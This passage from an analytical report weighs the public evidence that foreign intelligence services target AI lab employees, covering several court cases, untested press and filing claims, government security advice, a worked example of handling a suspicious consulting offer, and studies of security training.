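The police learned of D'iu after he followed a female employee's car for nearly 30 miles. She called 911 and found a patrol car. When officers contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date. He left California on his handlers' orders and came back several weeks later. The FBI searched his home in October and found employee dossiers and about $18,000 in cash. He has been in custody since 2 November.

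This is the strongest public evidence in the three cases that a foreign state profiles technology workers. Careers and relatives' names are easy to collect, but an assessment of someone's weaknesses suggests more thought and would help a recruiter decide whom to approach and how.

The reported filings don't show that the handlers wanted to befriend these employees, though. Following a woman until she calls the police would ruin most later attempts to win her trust. D'iu told investigators that his handlers had chosen the company because it was helping Ukraine. That motive fits harassment and data theft at least as well as recruitment. Another part of the Russian state could have used the same files for cultivation, but there is no public evidence that it did.

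D'iu is the only person in the case known to have been recruited online. His handlers found him through Telegram and, according to the FBI, paid him $15,000 in cash three times. D'iu told investigators that they said he was working for "the Motherland". If so, he knew whom he was helping and was recruited in the strict sense of the word. This admission comes from the FBI's account, and no court has yet tested it.

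The FBI says Russian services increasingly use criminals and other "disposable agents" for this sort of work. D'iu didn't need a job in AI or access to secrets. His handlers paid $45,000 plus equipment for somebody who could wait outside an office and knock on doors. His targets received no suspicious message, so training them to question unsolicited approaches would have done little to protect them.

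### Linwei Ding

Ding's case has gone furthest. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while working at the company. While at Google, he also secretly discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai.

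Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, about 19 months after he started copying the files, he downloaded them to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

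To convict someone of economic espionage, a jury has to find that they intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, whereas theft of trade secrets doesn't require any link to a government. On 20 August, seven months after the espionage convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding had this intent or knowledge, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, which Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

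Prosecutors had some evidence of a government link. In presentations to investors, Ding stressed China's national policies on AI. In late 2023 he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, saying he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. But founders in other countries also tell investors and grant committees that their companies serve national goals. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That doesn't sound like an operation an intelligence service planned.

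The US government continued to treat the case as serious, and on 19 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor that also runs entrepreneurship programmes. The government accuses them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets. It can impose sanctions without a jury's agreement, so they add little to the evidence from the trial. The China Money Network article about the sanctions said that Ding had been convicted of economic espionage and did not mention the acquittal two months earlier.

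*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the theft as apparently intended to benefit Chinese firms, which fits what is left of the verdict better. The startup that wanted Ding as its technology chief seems to have been a real employer offering a real job, and there is no public evidence that an intelligence service used the offer as a pretext. Ding also applied to the talent programme, so he approached the government there.

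The case proves that an employee took secrets from a leading AI company, but not that he passed them to a foreign state or that anyone cultivated him. It is also a poor guide to how a lab might lose a short algorithmic secret, because someone could pass on such a secret in conversation, but not the 2,000 pages he took.

The ruling may also matter for Alfozan, whose case is in the same federal court, though one judge's decision doesn't bind another. Ding had written in an application to a Chinese city government that he wanted to help China, and even that wasn't enough evidence of intent. A reply of "100" to a patriotic WhatsApp message would be weaker. To add an espionage charge, prosecutors will probably need to show what Alfozan planned to do with the recordings.

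### What a courtroom is likely to miss

None of the three cases follows the sequence of fake consultancies and paid trial reports described in the Five Eyes bulletin. This is only weak evidence against the idea that online cultivation is the usual way to get secrets out of AI companies, because each case left physical or digital traces, such as a recorder, a notebook or a set of uploads, whereas a conversation may leave none.

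An engineer who is fooled by a false investor may not have committed a crime. Someone who honestly believed they were discussing public research would be hard to convict of stealing trade secrets. The false investor may be abroad and using an invented name, and the lab might prefer to deal with the matter quietly. Prosecutors can win cases that began with online cultivation, as they did against the retired CIA officer Kevin Mallory. But Mallory knew he was dealing with intelligence officers, and an engineer who never finds out is much less likely to end up in court.

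The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | Claim supported | Online contact | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | Contact, if prosecutors describe the messages accurately | WhatsApp messages with a Saudi royal about a job | Judge granted release on bond; jury selection due on 20 January 2027 |
| D'iu | Profiling of staff, as alleged | Telegram, between D'iu and his handlers; none reported with the staff | Charged and in custody |
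| Ding | Theft of secrets, but not that he passed them to a government | None shown with an intelligence service | Theft conviction under appeal; acquitted of economic espionage |

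## Reported approaches that no court has tested

Most public claims about spies approaching AI staff come from company filings, newspapers and consultants, and nobody has cross-examined the people who made them. Some are still much better evidence than others.

### How to weigh a report

Suppose a lab's head of security tells a newspaper that Chinese spies write to the lab's engineers every week. The head of security is a good person to ask, because staff send suspicious messages to that office. But the evidence is strong if the FBI traced the accounts to an intelligence service, and weak if the security team counted flattering LinkedIn messages from strangers. Readers of the article often can't tell which happened.

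Details help because other people can check them. Unlike "We see this constantly", a claim like "Someone using a real Singaporean consultancy's name wrote to 11 engineers in March" is specific enough that someone could disprove it if it were false.

A report's credibility also depends on what the speaker gains from it. A head of security who wants a bigger budget may be telling the truth, but would have a reason to say the same thing if the threat were small. People are more convincing when they admit something that hurts them. Denials need the same scrutiny. A denial from Beijing would mean little, but if a dozen of the lab's engineers said they had never received such a message, that would be some evidence against the report.

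Articles that repeat the same anonymous source do not corroborate one another, and repetition can add mistakes. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, misstates the name and age of the arrested OpenAI engineer. It also reports that OpenAI's security briefings use old cases in which Russia sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms. That shows what OpenAI worries about, but not that anyone has tried it on OpenAI's staff.

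### Anthropic's stock-market filing

A company must describe its business and risks to the SEC before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) highlights two passages in it about staff.

In one document, Anthropic states as fact that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and expects this to continue. This is fairly good evidence, because Anthropic sees its own job applications and investors can sue over false statements in such a document. But the passage concerns people trying to get hired, not strangers befriending existing employees. The quoted sentence also doesn't identify the applicants or mention a government, and some people who apply under false names may just want the salary.

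In the other passage, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. That is closer to recruitment, but it describes something that might happen. Companies list risks very broadly because leaving out an important one can lead to a lawsuit, while a warning that never comes true does them little harm. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate".

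The word "could" may be slightly informative, though. American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, including in a 2021 ruling against Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Anthropic had known of a serious case of a state pressuring an employee, its lawyers would have had a reason to mention it. They would have had much less reason to mention a failed attempt, and none to mention one that Anthropic never noticed.

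### The Times of London on romance and investment

In 2025 the Times of London reported that Chinese and Russian intelligence services were using women who posed as investors, researchers and romantic partners to spy on American technology workers. The romantic version is usually called a honeytrap. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarises the investigation, which drew on interviews with five American intelligence experts.

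The best-known account is by James Mulvenon, who has studied espionage for three decades. He told the Times that he had recently received a huge number of sophisticated LinkedIn requests, all from the same type of young, attractive Chinese woman. He also described two women who tried to enter a Virginia conference on investment risk. They knew a great deal about the event and its participants but didn't get past security.

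Mulvenon's account is better than most because he is named and describes his own experience. But he doesn't explain how he knows that an intelligence service sent the requests. Criminals who run investment scams also use profiles of attractive young women, and they send far more messages than spies need to. The women in Virginia are harder to explain as part of a scam, though a salesperson or journalist might also study a guest list and turn up uninvited.

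Mulvenon is also an unusual target. He is chief intelligence officer at Pamir Consulting, which assesses risks for American companies that invest in China, so Chinese intelligence could have good reasons to take an interest in him that wouldn't apply to a software engineer. His job gives him a commercial interest in companies worrying about China, although it is also why he knows the subject.

In the report, an unnamed former intelligence officer who advises Silicon Valley founders describes a Russian woman who attended a "soft power" school and then disappeared for a decade. He said she reappeared as a cryptocurrency expert and married an American aerospace engineer while secretly gathering intelligence. He called such lifelong missions "very common". Outsiders can't check the story because it gives no name, date or employer, and even if it is true, one case wouldn't show how common such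 missions are.

Another anonymous first-hand account concerns investment. The head of a Silicon Valley biotechnology company entered a Chinese startup contest, where he had to wear a microphone while officials watched from the back. He won $50,000, which the organisers sent to his personal account instead of the company's. American authorities then froze his federal funding, and he had to dissolve the company. He suspected that they froze the funding because he had disclosed Asian investors. His story supports the warning that contest organisers collect information, but his own government caused the damage he describes.

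In the one example that reached a court, Klaus Pflugbeil received a two-year prison sentence after trying to sell Tesla's trade secrets to undercover agents for $15 million. He had worked for a manufacturer that Tesla later bought. The case involved no romance or false investor. None of the report's examples comes from an AI lab.

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The most prominent allegation of 2026 concerns Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. On 29 October, the New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that American authorities believed Alice Huang, an executive at the Singaporean data centre company Megaspeed and no relation to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese asset (summarised in Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy*). She had developed a close relationship with him and, in mid-2025, reportedly arranged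 for Megaspeed to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips.

In October 2023, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, told the BBC that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. He was attending a Five Eyes security summit in California, where officials warned technology companies about the theft of research in fields including artificial intelligence. The figure is MI5's estimate, not a court finding, and it covers all targets rather than AI researchers alone.

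Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he and Alice Huang met in 2023 and had a sexual relationship from the second half of 2024 until early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he was not ‘in love’ with Alice Huang* (2026). She had also called him for help when the authorities in Singapore detained her in 2025, and Nvidia's general counsel then asked the US Commerce Department about it. Jensen Huang denies sharing Nvidia's secrets with her.

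These admissions are reliable because they embarrassed him and he made many of them to Congress. They also confirm the officials' reported belief that the relationship existed. This makes the officials' other claims somewhat more credible, but an affair is much easier to observe than a link to an intelligence service.

According to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. Intercepted messages would be strong evidence, but the government hasn't published any, and the reports don't make clear what information she allegedly passed. It could have been secret chip designs or the delivery schedule that any large customer receives. China denies espionage, and Reuters couldn't reach Alice Huang for comment.

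In *How Honey Traps Work in China*, Tatlow and Feng quote Jürgen Kremb, an analyst of Chinese intelligence, who argues that someone with her access couldn't have refused the ministry. His argument doesn't show that the ministry asked her, and Tatlow and Feng write that who she really is remains undetermined.

Nvidia's defence has problems too. Its October statement was misleading, possibly because the spokesperson didn't know the facts. Reuters reported that Jensen Huang had misled the company's general counsel and marketing chief about the affair, so the company's denial is weak evidence. On 9 November, Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026) reported that the company saw no reason to think its secrets or national security had been compromised. But the independent directors were only starting their inquiry, so this was not one of its findings.

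Jensen Huang and Alice Huang were certainly in contact, but the public evidence that this was part of an intelligence operation is second-hand. The officials reportedly believed that he didn't know she was gathering information for China, so even by their account he wasn't strictly a recruit. The things she is publicly known to have wanted from him weren't technical. She bought chips, sought help when she was detained, and asked for a job at Nvidia, reportedly in government affairs and as late as May 2026. Either an intelligence service or an ambitious businesswoman might value all of those things.

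The case is weak evidence about online cultivation of AI researchers, because they spent time together in person at industry events. He also ran one of the world's most valuable companies and had a $2 billion order to approve, unlike an engineer who trains models.

### Lab insiders and first-hand accounts

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that has advised the US government, interviewed lab insiders for a 2025 report called *America's Superintelligence Project*. It concluded that the labs' security was too weak to stop a determined foreign state. Insiders are good witnesses to weak security because they know which colleagues can open which files and whether managers ignored a warning. They are much less likely to know who is behind a LinkedIn message. An anonymous employee's belief that spies have got into a lab is also not evidence of how they did it, and several employees may be repeating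 the same rumour.

A better source would be a researcher's own account of what a stranger wrote, what the stranger asked for next and why the researcher became suspicious, but no named AI researcher seems to have published one. The closest first-hand witnesses are Elsa Johnson, a Stanford student who studied China, and people who work on policy.

People in other fields have publicly described being approached. In *How To Avoid Honeypots*, Epshtein (2026) describes meeting a friendly Ukrainian woman, whom he calls a Russian agent, at a European conference in 2023. Uriel Epshtein runs the Renew Democracy Initiative, which supports Ukraine. The woman loved his travel stories and was eager to hear about his work and his chairman, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. As a 21-year-old intern, Epshtein had attended a State Department briefing on this danger and found it funny. When he noticed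 odd details about the woman, he at first explained them away.

He has little to gain from a story in which he was slow to notice, but he published it four days after Jensen Huang's letter, when the subject was in the news. He waited about three years to tell it, so other AI researchers may have similar stories they haven't told yet.

### Why approaches stay secret

A target who has come to like and trust a contact may never realise there is anything to report. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, says an executive may already be too emotionally invested to listen when a security professional raises concerns. Others stay quiet because they took money, broke a rule or fear for their visa. Jensen Huang hid his relationship for an ordinary reason, which also kept the matter from his company's lawyers.

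Companies don't want to alarm customers or tell a foreign service which of its accounts they have detected. Publishing a case may also identify the employee, which would discourage others from reporting approaches. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic has advertised for a specialist to investigate and write assessments of threats that include "nation-state targeting of the AI sector." Anthropic may therefore know more than it has published, but the advertisement doesn't show that it has found anything, since the threats listed also include terrorism and activism.

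Intelligence agencies can have good reasons not to tell even the target about a suspected approach. Officials briefed President Trump about Alice Huang in 2025, but the public learned of the suspicion only in late October 2026. Jensen Huang testified that nobody in the government had given him a "defensive briefing", a warning that a foreign service may be interested in someone. If that is correct, the agencies watched a suspected approach to one of the best-known executives in the world without telling him. It would be even easier for them to keep quiet about an engineer whom no newspaper was investigating.

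### Why warnings can exaggerate

The people who speak most often about the threat tend to benefit when others take it seriously. Officials may want a larger budget or tighter export controls, and journalists need stories to report. Constantin's article quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, as saying that Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries.

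AI labs have mixed incentives to disclose spying, because admitting that spies got in is embarrassing, but being a target suggests that a lab has something worth stealing. After Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking group that was using its Claude Code tool and that it believed was backed by the Chinese state, Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argued that the news also advertised the company's lead over its Chinese competitors. A lab that wants tighter controls on selling chips to China also has a political reason to mention Chinese spies.

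The warnings may still be true. People who spend 20 years catching spies often end up selling advice about spies, so ignoring everyone with a financial interest would exclude most of the experts. But their general claims about how often approaches happen deserve less weight than specific cases they can document.

### How much silence proves

There are almost no public cases of approaches to AI staff. How much this should count against the idea that such approaches are common depends on what share of them would become public anyway, as an example with invented numbers shows.

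Suppose intelligence services make 500 approaches to lab staff in a year. The target becomes suspicious in 20% of cases and tells the employer in 30% of those. Of the reported cases, 1% end up in public with enough detail to be convincing. The expected number of public cases is

500 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3

If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none at all is about e^(−0.3), or 74%. With only five approaches a year, it would be 99.7%. Someone who had thought that 500 and five were equally likely should therefore lower the probability of 500 from 50% to

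0.74 / (0.74 + 0.997) ≈ 43%

In this example, a year with no public cases hardly changes the probability that there were 500 approaches. But if 10% of reported cases became public instead of 1%, the expected number of public cases would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A year with none would then lower the probability of 500 approaches from 50% to about 5%.

Any estimate of how common these approaches are depends almost entirely on how often cases become public, which is the number outsiders know least about. That rate is probably low for labs and agencies. American defence contractors must report suspicious contacts to the government, so the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can publish percentages for them, but there doesn't seem to be a similar public count for AI labs.

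The silence of individual researchers is harder to explain. Many of them post constantly about their work and their employers, and could easily share a screenshot of a strange job offer. Reporters at ICIJ published details of the suspicious offers they received. If hundreds of lab employees a year were getting messages as clumsy as those, somebody would probably have written about it by now. The silence is decent evidence against a large wave of crude approaches, but much weaker evidence against skilful ones, which look like ordinary recruiting messages and give the recipient nothing unusual to post.

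| Type of evidence | If approaches were common | If they were rare | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand accounts by named AI researchers | Probably a few, mostly of clumsy attempts | None, or one | None known |
| Counts of approaches to lab staff | Likely to exist, but perhaps only inside labs and agencies | Little to count | None published |
| Court cases that began with a false recruiter contacting lab staff | Perhaps one every few years | None | None known |
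| Campaigns against people around the labs | Several | Occasional | A few, including fake Anthropic emails to policy experts |

This record fits slightly better with approaches being rare than with their being common, but it wouldn't be surprising either way. The labs' recent hiring of former intelligence officers doesn't settle the question, because a company would hire them whether it had found 50 approaches or only feared missing one.

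A lab could improve the evidence considerably without naming anyone, by publishing how many suspicious contacts its staff reported in a year and in how many cases investigators found a link to a foreign state. The figures would need careful interpretation, because if reports doubled after a training course, the most likely reason would be that the course had prompted staff to report more.

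## Advice on handling unsolicited approaches

Hostile approaches may be rare, but an AI researcher who receives an odd consulting offer still has to decide what to do with it. Governments have published plenty of advice on such messages, mostly for officials and soldiers.

### Who wrote the advice, and for whom

The Five Eyes agencies give very little advice in their June 2026 bulletin. They tell people who are being targeted to contact the corporate security office of their "institution or department", an office that a six-person startup does not have. The FBI also gives a phone number and a website for tips.

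CSIS adds practical steps to the Canadian copy, such as checking a person's profile before accepting their request and demanding more information from a questionable employer. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) refers job seekers to separate guidance called *Applicant Beware*. It covers suspicious adverts, scam recruiters and how to break off contact, according to a notice from Neighbourhood Alert, a British community messaging service.

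In Britain's older campaign, Think Before You Link, CPNI tells people to recognise a fake profile, realise the threat, report it and remove the contact. The campaign is also meant for business and academic staff, but the Government Security Profession's *Think Before You Link to the Civil Service and beyond* (2021) describes a run of LinkedIn adverts, with more than 85,000 views, that was aimed at the public sector. There doesn't seem to be a figure for how many technology workers the campaign has reached.

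The guidance closest to an AI startup's needs is NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023), a British booklet for founders and leaders of emerging technology companies. It recommends making one board member responsible for security, training everyone from their first day, and giving extra support to staff in exposed roles. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced that the other Five Eyes countries joined the Secure Innovation campaign on 28 October 2024. More than 500 companies had already adopted the British measures, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Five Eyes alliance launches ‘Secure Innovation’ campaign to protect tech startups*. The British government now offers to part-fund security reviews for up to 500 young technology organisations, according to NPSA's *Secure Innovation* web page. The American text, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*,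 is on an archived page that the government no longer updates.

The FBI has also warned companies directly, in a video released by April 2026. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the bureau's counterintelligence division, says in the video that spies use fake consultancies to get trade secrets as well as classified information. The law firm Steptoe summarised the video for its clients and added its own advice that companies should train engineers and contractors to report suspicious consulting requests, and should decide in advance when to call law enforcement.

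| Advice | Date | Main audience | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Before You Link | In use by 2021 | Officials, plus some business and academic staff | Recognise, realise, report, remove |
| Secure Innovation | October 2023, then October 2024 across the Five Eyes | Founders and leaders of technology startups | Raise concerns early, without fear of blame |
| Rozhavsky's video | April 2026 | Companies and people in sensitive jobs | Be suspicious of requests for white papers or consulting |
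| Five Eyes bulletin | June 2026 | Officials, soldiers and people close to government | Tell corporate security |

### Guidance written for AI developers

Most official security advice for AI developers concerns their models and computers. American and British agencies issued guidelines in November 2023 whose section on staff awareness covered risks to AI systems and secure coding, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*. The first guidance led by the AI Security Center at the US National Security Agency (NSA) covered deploying AI systems safely, SecurityWeek reported. In September 2026 the NSA and FBI joined the American cyber security agency CISA in warning AI companies about distillation, in which Chinese firms allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts to copy American models (Johnson (2026),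 in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* directs the NSA's centre to develop broader guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. An earlier bill would have required an "AI security playbook" that was expected to cover insider threats, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. No public guidance for lab staff seems to have followed. The NSA's list of AI announcements includes none between December 2025 and late June 2026, though the agency may have advised companies privately.

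The most relevant work on people comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, covered protecting the finished model. The sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), covers unpublished methods and describes 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. Participating experts rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from the weakest to the strongest. The report also treats casual conversations and conference talks as major risks that technical controls can't address alone.

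Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection so that a company can see what it would need against a given opponent. The first two consist mainly of good practice that many frontier labs may already follow. The levels can help a head of security plan a budget, but a researcher who receives a strange message needs much shorter guidance.

### How well the advice fits AI work

All the agencies want people to check who is contacting them, but some of their checks are out of date. CSIS still lists spelling mistakes as a sign of a false recruiter, but Rozhavsky warned that AI now makes the language of fraudulent messages flawless. CSIS also suggests demanding more details from the employer, but a well-prepared fake company will supply them. Calling the company on a number found independently is a better check.

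NZSIS advises people not to publicize that they hold a security clearance. Lab staff usually can't hide their employer, which is the main thing that attracts collectors, because it appears on their profiles and papers. They can still leave out details that help a collector choose between colleagues. "Machine learning engineer" tells most readers enough, so a profile doesn't need to add "leads data filtering for the next model."

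The advice on paid work varies most in tone. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, recommended "extreme caution" with offers of easy income for vague consulting. Rozhavsky reportedly went further, saying that someone who asks for a white paper or a consultation is "usually" a foreign intelligence officer or an agent of one. The quotation comes from Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), an AI-written summary that misspells his name, so the wording may not be exactly his. The claim is almost certainly wrong for AI staff, because so many honest investors and recruiters write to them.

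AI staff would be better off with a rule about which subjects they won't advise on than trying to guess whether each sender is genuine. An engineer who never gives paid advice on training methods while working at a lab doesn't need to work out which clients are spies. Following the rule means giving up some legitimate income, but most labs probably forbid such work already.

Telling the employer early is harder in AI than the agencies assume, because a researcher who reports a suspicious recruiter may also reveal an interest in leaving. Labs can reduce this problem by letting staff report to a security team that doesn't tell their managers. A founder has no one above them to report to, so their best option is probably an outside contact such as an FBI field office.

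The agencies also give mixed signals about blame. *Secure Innovation* asks companies to handle concerns sensitively and "without apportioning blame", but the June bulletin mentions prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances immediately before explaining how to report. Someone who has already sold two reports to a fake consultancy could easily conclude that it is safer not to report it.

A company can promise not to punish employees for being fooled or for replying to a stranger, if they come forward promptly, though it cannot promise this to anyone who knowingly sold secrets. It should probably extend the promise to employees who broke a minor rule on outside work, because a recruiter has the most leverage over them.

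### From receipt to report: an invented message

Suppose a researcher who works on training data at a frontier lab receives a LinkedIn message from a consultant. The consultant says she has read the researcher's 2024 paper and has a client who is investing in AI infrastructure. She says the client would pay $600 for a two-page note on which data-filtering methods work at large scale. She adds that public information is fine but practical insights would be more valuable, and that she needs an answer by Thursday.

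The researcher can decide how to respond without knowing who the person making the approach is. The client wants advice on training methods from someone whose job is to develop them. Even a note based entirely on published papers would show which of those papers the researcher takes seriously. The answer is therefore no, even if the client is an honest investor.

The researcher should first save the message and the profile, because the sender can delete both. Removing the contact should come last, as it does in the four Rs, because someone who blocks the sender straight away may lose the evidence.

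A brief check can still help the security team. The researcher looks up the consultancy without using any link in the message, and finds that its website names no staff and that hundreds of other companies share its address. Many honest small firms look like this. If the consultancy were well known, the researcher could call its published number and ask whether the woman works there. The result wouldn't change the researcher's answer to her offer, but a failed check would make the report more urgent.

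The report should take about five minutes and include the screenshots, the date and a sentence on what the consultant wanted. The researcher should also say whether they replied or opened a link, and whether they know of anyone else who got the same message. They can then ignore the consultant or decline in one line, without explaining the lab's rules or suggesting a colleague.

Playing along to unmask her would be a mistake, because it would give a possible intelligence officer more conversation to exploit. Whether to continue the contact is for investigators to decide. The researcher can also report the profile to LinkedIn, which forbids fake accounts and has said it looks for state-sponsored abuse, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers* (2026).

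The security team then asks the rest of the data team and finds that five colleagues received almost the same message that week, which the researcher couldn't have learned. An expert network looking for one specialist might also write to six people, so this doesn't prove that the consultant is a spy. But six messages to one small team justify a call to the FBI, which a single message probably wouldn't.

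If the researcher had already written a note for the same client last month and taken the $600, the report would be more embarrassing but also more useful. The researcher should stop work, keep the messages and payment records, and tell the security team about the money at the start. Odd payments are the kind of detail investigators want. In the Associated Press' *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (2026), an FBI official said people had told the bureau it was "kind of weird" to get paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual payment system.

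If the consultant was honest, the researcher has lost $600 and her client will find another expert.

### Does security training work?

The best trials of security training test training against phishing, and their results are discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to no training or to one of several kinds, shown on screen when an employee fell for an email.

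Trained employees failed the phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Recently taking the organisation's yearly security course made no significant difference. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

One reason is that people barely looked at the training, spending a minute or less on the page in about three-quarters of cases. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may already have been more careful.

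An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), is more encouraging about reporting. It followed more than 14,000 employees at a large company for 15 months. Training pages shown after a click didn't make employees more resilient, and may have made them more likely to click again. But employees who noticed a suspicious email often reported it within minutes, and they kept reporting throughout the study. A company can benefit from the reports of its few most alert employees even if it can't make everyone else more careful.

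Two small Dutch experiments are closer to elicitation because the deception happened in conversation. In the first, from 2015, Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues sent people to ask 118 employees for their office keys. Of those who had not been warned about such tricks, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those who had. In the second, callers tried to talk 48 employees into downloading software from an untrusted website. They succeeded with 12 of the 26 who had not been warned, one of the 11 warned a week earlier, and six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier.

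The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the experiments suggest that a warning about a specific trick can work, and that people may forget it within two weeks. If so, a yearly course would do little for a researcher who hears from a fake investor eight months later. A short reminder just before a big conference might help more.

Phishing results carry over only partly to online cultivation, because a patient recruiter gives the target many chances to become suspicious. Small improvements could therefore add up. Suppose a recruiter makes six increasingly sensitive requests, and each has a 10% chance of prompting the target to report him. The chance that the target reports him at some point is

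1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

If training raised the chance at each request to 12%, a gain about as small as the one in San Diego, the total would be

1 − 0.88⁶ ≈ 54%

This assumes that each request gives the target a fresh chance to notice. But someone who has come to like the recruiter may be less likely to question the fifth request than the first, so the true gain is probably smaller. A report after the sixth request may also be too late to protect the secret, though it can still help colleagues.

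Phishing tests also differ in having a clear wrong answer. Most consulting offers are honest, so training that made engineers refuse every stranger would look successful in a trial but harm hiring and research. A fair test would also have to count how many honest messages people rejected. It would have to deceive employees for weeks or months, which few companies or ethics boards would accept. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

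The official campaigns therefore rely on weaker evidence. Advert views show reach, and counting the companies that adopted some measures doesn't show whether those measures stopped anyone. CPNI's campaign pack sensibly suggests that employers evaluate their reporting statistics after a 12-week campaign, though a rise in reports would be hard to interpret.

NPSA's booklet includes one clear success. In 2020 a Russian tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malware at one of the company's factories, and the plan failed because the employee reported it. The plotters were criminals rather than spies, and their request was so blatant that the employee needed no training to recognise it. The case therefore supports giving staff an easy way to report approaches more than it supports teaching them the signs of a fake profile.

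### What companies get back from the government

A company has more reason to report an approach if it learns something in return. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, some executives complain that the government's help against foreign spies is often one-sided. Military investigators reply that they are helping companies protect themselves. Both sides could be right, since an agency can give a company a good general briefing but never tell it what became of its report.

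Agencies have reasons not to tell a lab that a consultancy is a front. Doing so may reveal how they found out, and the warning could reach the consultancy. But general briefings about fake consultancies are a poor substitute for names. A lab that knows the 13 web domains seized in June can search its email for them in an afternoon and ask any employee who corresponded with one what they sent.

Rozhavsky has offered to have FBI staff meet companies and take leads from them. A lab that accepts will at least know whom to call, but the government's wider effort is patchy. According to *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the House Intelligence Committee's July hearing, the White House has told security agencies to protect advanced AI, but the United States has no counterintelligence programme specifically for the AI industry. Seth Jones, a former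 Special Operations Command official, told the committee that federal agencies had received extra duties to protect American quantum technology but nothing comparable for AI.

IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the Trump administration has also disbanded a technology theft strike force run by the Justice and Commerce Departments. Earlier in the year, Steptoe had told clients that it expected the strike force's work to remain a priority whoever led the Justice Department. Prosecutors can still bring technology theft cases, but companies have one fewer specialised team to approach.

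Labs could warn each other about suspicious approaches. They already share an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Foundational Security Practices* advises members to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. If one lab's staff reported a dubious consultancy, the forum could pass the firm's name to the other labs the same day, without saying who had received the message. The labs would need to label such names as unproven, because some would belong to honest firms that looked suspicious only because of a poor website.

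## How AI companies watch for recruitment, and the costs

A lab can warn its staff about a dubious consultancy only after somebody has noticed it, so the largest AI companies also vet employees, limit what each one can see, and pay investigators to look for signs of trouble. Most of these measures are much better at protecting files than at preventing employees from revealing information in conversation.

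### Closed rooms and shared passwords

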